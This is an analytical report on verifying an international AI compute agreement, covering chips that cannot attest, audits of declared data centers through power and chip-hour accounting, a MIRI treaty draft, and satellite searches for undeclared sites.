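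The A100 is a partial exception, because Microsoft announced a confidential computing service that used an A100 feature called Ampere Protected Memory. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* calls that feature "more of a proof-of-concept" and describes attestation at the time as "effectively just Hopper". NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists hardware for one type of confidential computing, including the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 server card, but not the A100 or any gaming card. A chip's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it lacks support, since the list also omits the Blackwell Ultra chips on which NVIDIA has tested the feature.

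Some new chips cannot attest either. The GB10, a small Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer, does not support confidential computing, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another thread on the forum. A verifier therefore has to identify the exact chip model, not just the generation.

Google's TPUs gained their security hardware in the sixth generation, so earlier ones probably cannot attest. It is less clear whether Amazon's Trainium chips, Huawei's Ascend chips and most of AMD's Instinct chips can. Even if a Huawei chip can sign a report, an American verifier would have to trust Huawei's keys.

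### How much computing they represent

Epoch AI's sales estimates from January 2026 list each chip model separately, so one can add up the sales of those that cannot attest. This table shows shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

| Chips | Can they attest? | Number sold | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 (the version for China) | Not in a usable way | 1.0 million | 320,000 | 1.6% |
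| Google TPUs before the sixth generation | Probably not | 3.3 million | 820,000 | 4% |
| AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips | Unclear for most | 4.4 million | 2.9 million | 14% |

(The last row uses Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million Trainium2s instead of Epoch AI's earlier, higher estimate.)

Between about 6% and 20% of the world's AI computing power comes from chips that cannot attest, depending on how many of the chips in the last row can. Documents from three companies could resolve most of that uncertainty.

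The A100 figure is too low because the estimates begin in 2022, and Epoch AI dates the first A100 shipments to June 2020. If NVIDIA sold A100s as fast in 2020 and 2021 as it did in 2022, which probably overstates the earlier sales, there would be another 1.1 million. The total would then be about 670,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

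The older TPUs have more computing power than the A100s in the table but should be easier to account for. Google kept them, so a verifier can ask one company where they are. The A100s went to buyers all over the world, and some have probably changed hands since.

### Why their share shrinks

If the world's computing capacity doubles every D months and the number of old chips stays the same, their share after t months is

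share now ÷ 2^(t ÷ D)

With a doubling time of 10 months, the share falls to a sixteenth in 40 months. The latest measured rate is slightly faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the new capacity sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will soon grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

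With a doubling time of nine months, the share falls to 1/16 of its starting value in 36 months and to about 1/22 in 40. The A100 and A800 would go from 1.6% of the total at the end of 2025 to 0.1% at the end of 2028. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, the share at the end of 2028 would be 0.2%.

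Failures and scrapping reduce the share further, but nobody seems sure how fast. Epoch AI estimates that an NVIDIA chip typically lasts three to six years, and calls exact figures "a matter of controversy". NVIDIA was still selling A100s in late 2023, so by that estimate some will run until late 2029. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after four years.

Old chips also use more electricity per operation. Epoch AI lists a maximum draw of 400 watts for the A100 and 1,200 watts for the B200, but the B200 computes eight times as fast, so the A100 needs about 2.7 times as much energy per operation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing per watt improved 1.34× a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips, so the gap keeps widening.

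Saving electricity is a fairly weak reason to scrap an A100. Cooling and other overheads roughly double a chip's power use. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an A100 nonstop for a year costs about $560, and the same computing on a B200 costs about $210. Replacing the A100 would take an eighth of a B200, which costs about $4,600, so the savings of $350 a year would take 13 years to cover the price. Owners who are short of power have a better reason to switch, because B200s would give them 2.7 times as much computing from the same supply. But they would probably sell their A100s rather than destroy them.

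### Old chips keep their computing power

High demand for computing gives buyers a reason to take old chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for about four years. After that, they can still run finished models or do smaller training jobs. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that old chips are still useful and do not lose value very fast. Resale is a problem for a verifier because a chip becomes harder to trace when it moves from a large cloud company to a small second-hand buyer.

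The A100s and A800s, together equivalent to 320,000 H100s, could do about 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, twice as much as the largest training runs known in late 2025. Nobody is likely to gather all of these chips, but a government might gather a tenth of them.

Suppose it hides 100,000 A100s, equal in computing power to about 32,000 H100s, and a tenth of those still working fail each year. Suppose also that the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year.

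| End of | Largest training run | What the hidden chips can do in 90 days | Share of the largest run | What the same result would have taken in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 | 20% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^25 | 0.6% | 7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 6 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^25 | 0.1% | 2 × 10^27 |

These chips soon stop mattering for a full training run at the largest scale. At the end of 2026 they would need nearly seven years to match the largest run, and a year later they would need almost 40. By then, a verifier who only wanted to stop someone from secretly catching up with the leaders could ignore them.

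By the end of 2027, the hidden chips could train a model as capable as one that took 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 (last column), which is more than anyone was known to have used at the time. If models are dangerous above a certain level of ability, old chips get closer to being able to train one every year, even as they break down. Threefold progress may not continue, however. The A100 may also benefit less from new methods because it can't train with the 8-bit floating-point numbers that newer chips use.

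Smaller training jobs need very few old chips. In 90 days, about 1,000 A100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training runs. In the same time, 100 could reach the draft's limit on post-training, and ten could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts. A thousand chips is 0.1% of the A100s and A800s sold since 2022.

A treaty could also stop old chips' share of the total from falling. That share falls only because factories keep making new chips, so a limit on chip production would freeze it at its level when the limit took effect. A ban on large training runs would similarly stop the figures in the second column of the table from growing.

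### What a verifier could do about them

The easiest option is to exempt old chips, but the verifier would have to accept whatever computing those chips can do. An exemption would also make them more valuable, because anyone planning a secret training run would want unchecked chips. Exempting only small holdings would be safer. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents at an unmonitored site would allow about 50 A100s, or six ordinary servers.

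A government could instead buy the chips and destroy them. Epoch AI uses an average original price of about $12,000 for an A100, so paying that for every A100 and A800 sold since 2022 would cost about $12 billion. This is about a tenth of what NVIDIA earned from AI computing hardware in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year. Used chips might cost less, although a large buyer would push up the price. Because an A100 can't reliably sign a challenge to prove its identity, inspectors would need physical evidence:

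1. They compare the serial number with the chipmaker's sales records.
2. They run a test to make sure that the chip works and performs like an A100. Otherwise an owner could hand in a dead card, or put the serial number of a good chip on a cheap one.
3. They remove the cooler and crush the processor itself, since someone could move an intact processor to a new board.
4. They mark the chip as destroyed in the registry and keep the remains, so that another inspector can check them.

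If one inspector could process an eight-GPU server in an hour, a million chips would take about 125,000 hours, or 70 people working for a year. That labor is affordable, but an owner who wants to cheat will not sell, so a buy-back would mostly remove chips from people who had no plans to misuse them. It would also leave fewer second-hand chips for a cheater to buy.

Gathering the chips at monitored sites lets their owners keep using them. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends this approach to governments as part of what it calls Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would trace nearly all existing chips and move them to licensed data centers called "whitesites", and each side's auditors could inspect the other side's data centers. Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler version that could start immediately, in which inspectors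 count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. The site would also have to hand over the remains of any chip that fails.

The main drawback of keeping old GPUs is the space and power they need. A million A100s would draw about 0.8 gigawatts, including overheads. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data center at 1.1 gigawatts, with computing capacity equal to 700,000 H100s. The A100s would need nearly three-quarters as much power for less than half as much computing. Many owners might therefore prefer to sell them.

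External monitoring leaves the chips where they are. Baker and colleagues describe how owners could add network taps to existing hardware to record what the chips send each other, and sensors to measure things like power use. A power meter can show that a server was mostly idle, or that it worked much harder than its owner declared. It can't reliably show what the server was working on, so someone would still have to re-run samples of the declared work on a trusted computer.

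Scher and Thiergart also suggest putting a secure processor next to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one version could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years. Their simpler idea is to limit the bandwidth between each group of, say, 128 chips and everything outside it. This works well against large training runs, but a group of 128 A100s could still do about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days on its own, slightly over the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

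Nobody has built and tested these devices at scale, so their price is a guess. A million A100s fill about 127,000 eight-GPU servers, so every $1,000 spent per server would add $127 million.

| Option | Main cost | Evidence the verifier needs | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt them | Almost none | Proof that a chip or site qualifies | Everything the exempt chips can do |
| Buy and destroy them | Up to about $12 billion for A100s and A800s | A test of each chip, then its crushed remains | Work on chips that owners keep |
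| Gather them | Moving them, plus 0.8 gigawatts of power | A count, cameras and the remains of failed chips | Work on undeclared chips, or misuse at the site |
| Monitor them in place | Devices for about 127,000 servers | Intact seals, matching records and the remains of failed chips | Work on undeclared chips, or tricks that fool the devices |

A combination of these options would probably work best. Large owners could accept monitoring, because they have many chips in a few places and can spread the cost. Buying back chips makes more sense for small owners, because an inspector might otherwise have to travel to see a single server. All four options assume that the verifier knows who has the chips.

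### Gaming cards and other consumer hardware

Makers still sell new gaming cards that cannot attest, so waiting does not solve the problem. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* found that some gaming cards can do heavy AI work in place of data center GPUs and are largely exempt from export controls. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, so its totals don't show how many are in use.

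Gaming cards are much less suited to training large models. The RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card from 2025, has 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100. Training a trillion-parameter model takes more than 10 TB of memory, so it would require at least 310 of these cards for memory alone. Gaming cards also lack the fast direct links that let data center GPUs work as one machine, so they would spend more time waiting for data.

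The main argument for leaving consumer hardware alone is that nobody could secretly gather enough of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, and thinks someone would notice if it did. He adds that even the largest decentralized training run so far used proper AI chips. Alexander helped write Plan A, so his support for the estimate is not independent.

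The argument is convincing for phones and laptops and for the largest models, but much weaker for gaming cards and lower thresholds. Suppose a gaming card has a fifth of an H100's computing power and loses half of that to slow connections. A cheat would need 3,200 cards to do 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That many cards would fit in a warehouse, and a few dozen front companies could buy them without attracting much attention. Fortune (2025) quotes a note from Yardeni Research, a market research firm, on networks that already pool unused chips in homes, offices, universities and crypto-mining servers. Yardeni could not determine how many GPUs these networks connect.

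Better algorithms also weaken the argument over time. At the same threefold yearly rate, a model that takes 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train today would take about 0.2% to 0.4% in three years. Alexander accepts a version of this problem. He writes that once hardware like a university's can train a dangerous model, rivals can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The agreement in Plan A is therefore meant to be temporary.

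Growth in consumer hardware is a slower problem. Alexander does not expect its total computing power to double until the mid-2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If production seemed likely to double, Plan A would have governments cap it with tradable permits, or have makers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. A redesign would not change the cards that people already own.

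## Declaring data centers and counting the chips inside

A chip registry lists individual chips, while a data center declaration describes a whole site, including its power supply, its network and the people who use it. It is harder to lie consistently about a whole site, because a company that adds 3,000 undeclared chips to a building also has to power and cool them.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report recommends tracking mainly chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. But a chip registry can't show what the chips at a site did, so a verifier also needs declarations.

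### What a declaration contains

Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare which large clusters they own and how they use them. Declarations of use are much more sensitive than declarations of ownership, because they include model weights, training data and code. Companies would submit them through systems that let a verifier run tests without keeping a copy.

| What the company declares | What the verifier can do with it |
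|---|---|
| Address and floor plan | Look for rooms that are not on the plan |
| Owner and operator | Work out who is responsible for a violation |
| Types, numbers and serial numbers of chips | Compare them with sales records and the registry |
| Power capacity, including backup generators | Limit how many chips could be running |
| Network links inside and outside the site | See which chips could train a model together |
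| Users and the work they ran | Check whether this work explains all the computing |
| Planned changes | Inspect new chips before they start work |

### Auditing a site

Suppose a company declares a site with 70,000 H100s. An audit could go like this:

1. **Compare the declaration with sales records.** The sellers' invoices should add up to 70,000 H100s. The verifier needs records from server makers and resellers too, since NVIDIA's own count of Megaspeed's purchases was 50,000 GPUs too low.
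2. **Count the racks.** The chips would fill 8,750 eight-GPU servers, or nearly 2,200 racks with four servers in each. Inspectors also compare the rooms with the floor plan. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants, where it visits during construction to make sure that nobody builds hidden rooms or pipes.
3. **Sample chip identities.** Inspectors check a random selection of chips against the declaration.
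4. **Compare the power drawn with the declared work.** Extra chips should show up as extra electricity.
5. **Repeat the audit after changes.** A new delivery or a new power line can make last month's count useless.

Inspectors have to pick serial numbers from the declaration and check that those chips are in the building, and also pick slots in the building at random and check that the chip in each one is on the declaration. Only the second check can find undeclared chips. If the site has 3,500 of them, they fill nearly 5% of the slots, and checking about 60 slots gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

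That test is cheap and powerful, but it covers only the rooms that inspectors can enter. The electricity meter can also reveal chips behind a false wall.

### Checking the electricity meter

Scher and colleagues give an H100's power consumption as 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so the site should draw

declared chips × power per chip × overhead = 70,000 × 700 W × 2 = 98 MW

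Suppose the meter shows an average of 100 MW. The extra 2 MW could be due to hot weather or to about 1,400 undeclared H100s. If the whole calculation is accurate only to within 5%, the verifier has to accept a gap of up to 5 MW. That is enough to power

5,000,000 W ÷ (700 W × 2) ≈ 3,570 H100s

which could do about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Newer chips would make the gap worse. The same 5 MW could run about 2,080 B200s, which have the computing power of 5,200 H100s.

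A good electricity meter is much more accurate than 5%. The larger errors come from the other numbers in the calculation. For example, if the overhead is really 1.9 instead of 2, the declared chips need only 93 MW, which leaves nearly 5 MW for undeclared chips.

The power per chip is even less certain, because chips don't draw their maximum all the time. If the declared chips average 525 watts but the company claims 700, they need only 73.5 MW of the declared 98 MW. The other 24.5 MW could run 17,500 undeclared H100s at full power, and the total would still match the declaration.

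Power meters measure the chips' consumption more precisely when they are closer to the chips. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data center, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power that other equipment uses. With meters on the unit that supplies each server, the verifier no longer has to subtract the power used for cooling. Measuring each chip separately would be more precise, but Baker and colleagues say it may require redesigning the servers. Inspectors also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They can check the metered power against the size of the cooling system and the heat it gives off.

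The verifier also has to check whether the declared work needed all the computing that the chips did.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The verifier measures how much computing a known site did and works out how much of it went to declared work. If nearly all of it did, the remainder is too small to include a large secret job.

Over 90 days, 70,000 chips running nonstop provide about 151 million chip-hours. Suppose the company declares training runs that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. An H100 at 40% utilization does about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the declared work explains

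2 × 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 139 million chip-hours

The remaining 12 million chip-hours are 8% of the total. They equal 5,700 H100s running for the whole period, enough for about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The weak point of this method is the utilization figure. If the company secretly reached 50%, its declared work took only 111 million chip-hours, leaving another 28 million for hidden work, enough for 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could protect itself by assuming 50% for everyone, but that would leave more than a quarter of the chip-hours unexplained for an honest company that managed only 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies become more efficient, though this could mean giving engineering know-how to a rival.

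Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the power that the chips draw:

total operations = power × time × operations per unit of energy

This avoids guessing how efficient the company was, but the energy needed per operation depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because that can be faster than storing the results. The verifier has to limit how much repetition a company can claim, or the company could pass off secret work as repeated calculations.

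The verifier could also compare power use and network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. This could reveal that a company has found a more efficient way to do that work, because the new method would probably change the pattern. But the company might finish the work early and imitate the expected pattern while doing something else.

All three methods depend on the declared work being real, so the verifier still has to re-run samples of it. A company could declare the same job twice, or add pointless calculations to its code and never run them. Duplicates are fairly easy to look for, but Baker and colleagues consider padding the code the hardest of these tricks to counter.

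Some work at the site may have nothing to do with AI. A verifier could ask for this work to run on other kinds of chips, or check whether it makes sense for the company. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

An unexplained 8% would not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases.

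### Chips with attestation turned off

Compute accounting is especially useful for chips that can attest but ran with attestation turned off. They produce no signed record, but they still draw power and add to the site's chip-hours.

The two kinds of evidence can also work together. Suppose each signed certificate records how much computing it covers, and the certificates from the site add up to 136 million chip-hours. If the meters show that all 70,000 chips were busy for the full 151 million chip-hours, the company has to explain the other 15 million, which is as much as 7,000 chips running the whole time would use. The gap is the same whether the company turned attestation off or deleted the certificates.

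Much of this system doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues list several pieces that still need work:

- sensors that both sides can trust, or proof that existing ones are good enough
- a reliable way to predict the best utilization and the power pattern for a given job
- tamper-proof enclosures for servers
- small clusters secured by both sides, where the verifier can re-run declared work

Keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues think this approach suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. At the 100 MW site, even 1% of the chip-hours would be enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit for training runs in the MIRI draft.

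### What governments require now

Most current rules on data centers concern energy and water, and none of the main ones gives a verifier a count of AI chips.

The European Union has the broadest reporting system. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of IT equipment have to report their installed power, energy use, water use and waste heat every year, along with rough measures of server capacity. Five hundred kilowatts can run about 400 H100s and their servers, so the rule covers most sites that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. But operators don't have to report how many AI chips a site has, and sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

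The United States came closer to counting chips in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on large AI training runs and computing clusters. The rule would have applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s depending on the number format. The executive order behind it called for reporting each cluster's location and total computing power, from which a verifier could have estimated the number of chips. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the department appears never to have finalized the rule. The inventory logs required of Data Center Validated End Users remain more useful to a verifier than any general US reporting rule.

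China reviews the energy use of large new projects and sets efficiency targets for data centers. Its government also publishes national totals for computing capacity, so it must collect some figures, but no public rule appears to require owners to list their chips.

New American measures in 2026 mostly respond to worries about electricity bills and water. *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use* (Nieto-Munoz, 2026) describes a New Jersey law that requires operators to report twice a year, listing their backup power supplies and giving separate figures for the energy used by cooling and by IT equipment. A verifier could use those figures in the power check instead of guessing how much energy goes to cooling. *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that California's governor also signed bills on data centers' energy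 use and their share of grid costs.

Two bills in Congress would go further but would still not require a chip count. The Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose who owns each site and how much energy and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). The other would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). A site just under 50 MW could run about 35,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

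Public energy reports could help a verifier by showing which large sites exist and roughly how many chips each could power. They are weak evidence on their own, because a megawatt can run old chips, new chips or ordinary web servers.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

The treaty draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be declared. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would count, as would a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

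Within 120 days, each country would have to register all these clusters and gather them in monitored facilities. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

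Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would monitor the chips' work with cameras, power measurements and re-runs. If they couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

The draft's appendix on locating existing chips sets a schedule that starts with the largest clusters:

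| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities should find it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines closely match the time each cluster would need to break the ban on large training runs, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. But the limit on post-training is ten times lower, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed it in 1.2 days, long before the deadline for finding the cluster. The schedule also conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives countries 120 days to register even the smallest covered clusters.

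National authorities would first require owners to report their clusters. They would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server makers, and interview people who build and maintain data centers. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about paying owners to hand over or store their chips, and about undercover agents who pose as buyers or sellers. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them. Satellite images and power lines would mainly help find large sites.

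Foreign inspectors would accompany major chip transfers and check samples of the sales data, because a government might deliberately overlook its own clusters. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. However, the inspection would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although refusing would look suspicious.

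### Objections to the proposal

Governments may not want rivals to know where their chips are or what they do. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty. The treaty is a good precedent for revealing locations, but it is less reassuring about lighter checks at military sites, since a government would probably choose such a site for a secret training run. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so any other country that declared its chips would reveal them to both.

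Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and delay useful advances. They argue that the alternative is a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably reject that trade-off.

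Scher and colleagues reject the cheaper plan of tracking only new chips because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. Old A100s remain a problem for the same reason.

The agreement would also concentrate power. A government that has gathered a country's chips in a few buildings can more easily decide who uses them, and a rival can more easily disable them. Scher and colleagues consider this vulnerability an advantage because it would deter countries from breaking the agreement. They admit that officials could abuse the monitoring, but argue that the current path is worse, since a company that built superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument depends on how likely someone is to build superintelligence without an agreement. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. However,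 the council could start with just two members, and every other country would be letting a body in which it had no vote supervise its chips.

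## Searching for undeclared data centers

An audit can confirm everything in a company's declaration and still miss a site that the company left out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not detect its secret weapons program. To find an undeclared site, a verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the owner, such as satellite images, electricity records or a tip from an employee.

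### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research center, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel in a few buildings and found it all there. In other buildings at the center, which routine inspections did not cover, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq also secretly used an inspected reactor to make a few grams of plutonium, and it was building enrichment plants at sites it had never declared.

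The IAEA discovered the scale of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to open any site to inspectors. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks driving off with enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Earlier inspections had confirmed what Iraq declared, but nobody had checked whether it had declared everything.

In 1997, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to accept. It widened what countries have to report and where inspectors can go:

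- Countries describe every building on a nuclear site, including buildings with no nuclear material.
- They report related research and the manufacture of key equipment, such as centrifuge parts.
- Inspectors can ask to enter other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building at a site they are already visiting.
- They can wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of uranium or plutonium.

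The IAEA also words its conclusions differently depending on this access. For a country with only the older type of agreement, it concludes that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the country also applies the protocol, the IAEA can eventually conclude that all of the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. A verifier of AI chips should likewise distinguish findings about declared chips from findings about all chips.

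Chips are harder to search for than enriched uranium in one way. Uranium can leave particles that inspectors detect years later, but a computer gives off heat and draws power only while it runs. If the owner removes the chips, an inspector may find only an empty room with a lot of cooling equipment.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies the nuclear checks to both parts of the Iraqi problem, which for AI are chips hidden at declared data centers and data centers that were never declared. At a declared data center, inspectors would compare the building with its floor plan and search the areas that supposedly contain no chips. They would also inspect items leaving the site and use cameras, in case someone moves chips during a visit. To find undeclared data centers, a verifier would rely on evidence such as satellite images and purchases of data center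 equipment.

### What is visible from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows beside the building. A substation is usually nearby, and in the United States it looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, substations are often inside a building, but the cables still come out of it.

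Construction is easier to spot than a finished site because it changes a large area of land over many months. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images that show cleared land and new buildings, but at 10 meters per pixel the images are far too coarse to show cooling fans. A verifier could use them to find candidate sites and then buy sharper images of only those sites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost at least $144 million.

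The sweep would also have to be frequent. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China routinely builds 100 MW data centers in under 12 months. A verifier that compared images once a year could see an empty field in one image and a finished building in the next.

Images are useful for exposing false statements about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, which had been offered permits for 15.

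In both cases, people already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too generic. The outside of a site changes little once it is finished, and clouds can block the view.

Heat might help reveal undeclared data centers, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel, so a building of 2,000 square meters covers about 160 pixels. But factories are hot too, and cooling towers release much of their heat as water vapor, which does not warm the roof. Nobody seems to have published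 a success rate for finding AI data centers this way.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) began with 13 large American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI now covers other countries as well. Its method goes roughly like this:

1. **Get a lead.** Most leads come from news, company announcements, social media and other databases. Researchers also come across sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, they found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.
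2. **Find the exact place.** After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.
3. **Count the cooling equipment.** They identify the type of cooling, the number of units and the number and size of the fans.
4. **Estimate the power.** A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit.
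5. **Estimate the chips.** Sales and ownership data suggest which chips the company was probably installing at the time.

The formula for the power of the computing equipment is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit listed.

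To get from power to chips, they use

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses NVIDIA's B200s, which draw up to 1,200 watts each. With Epoch AI's combined overhead of 1.74, that is

100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

or about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. In the example, that means a range of about 86,000 to 168,000 H100-equivalents, even if the guess about the chip model is right. Product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. The researchers once mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design poses a different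 problem because it can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

Other documents help narrow the range. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, six estimates from permits, company statements, cooling equipment and chip counts put each building between 139 and 190 MW. Permits are much harder to find online in some countries, and a government hiding a site would presumably not publish any.

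On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI, a small research group using mostly public sources, estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most owners of the sites in the database announced their projects, sought permits or attracted news coverage, so the estimate isn't a detection rate for hidden sites. A government might find more than Epoch AI, which puts most of its effort into the largest sites, mostly covers those that opened in 2024 or later, and has no power to demand records.

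Epoch AI warns that many smaller data centers, under 100 MW each, could add up to a significant amount of computing. By the calculation above, a single site just under that size could have nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Data centers under 100 MW are common. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 facilities in China with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, an average of roughly 24 MW each. Before their count, published estimates of China's total data center capacity differed by a factor of 15.

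### The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the campus's computing power in November 2026.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, which suggests a total of 286 MW of IT power.

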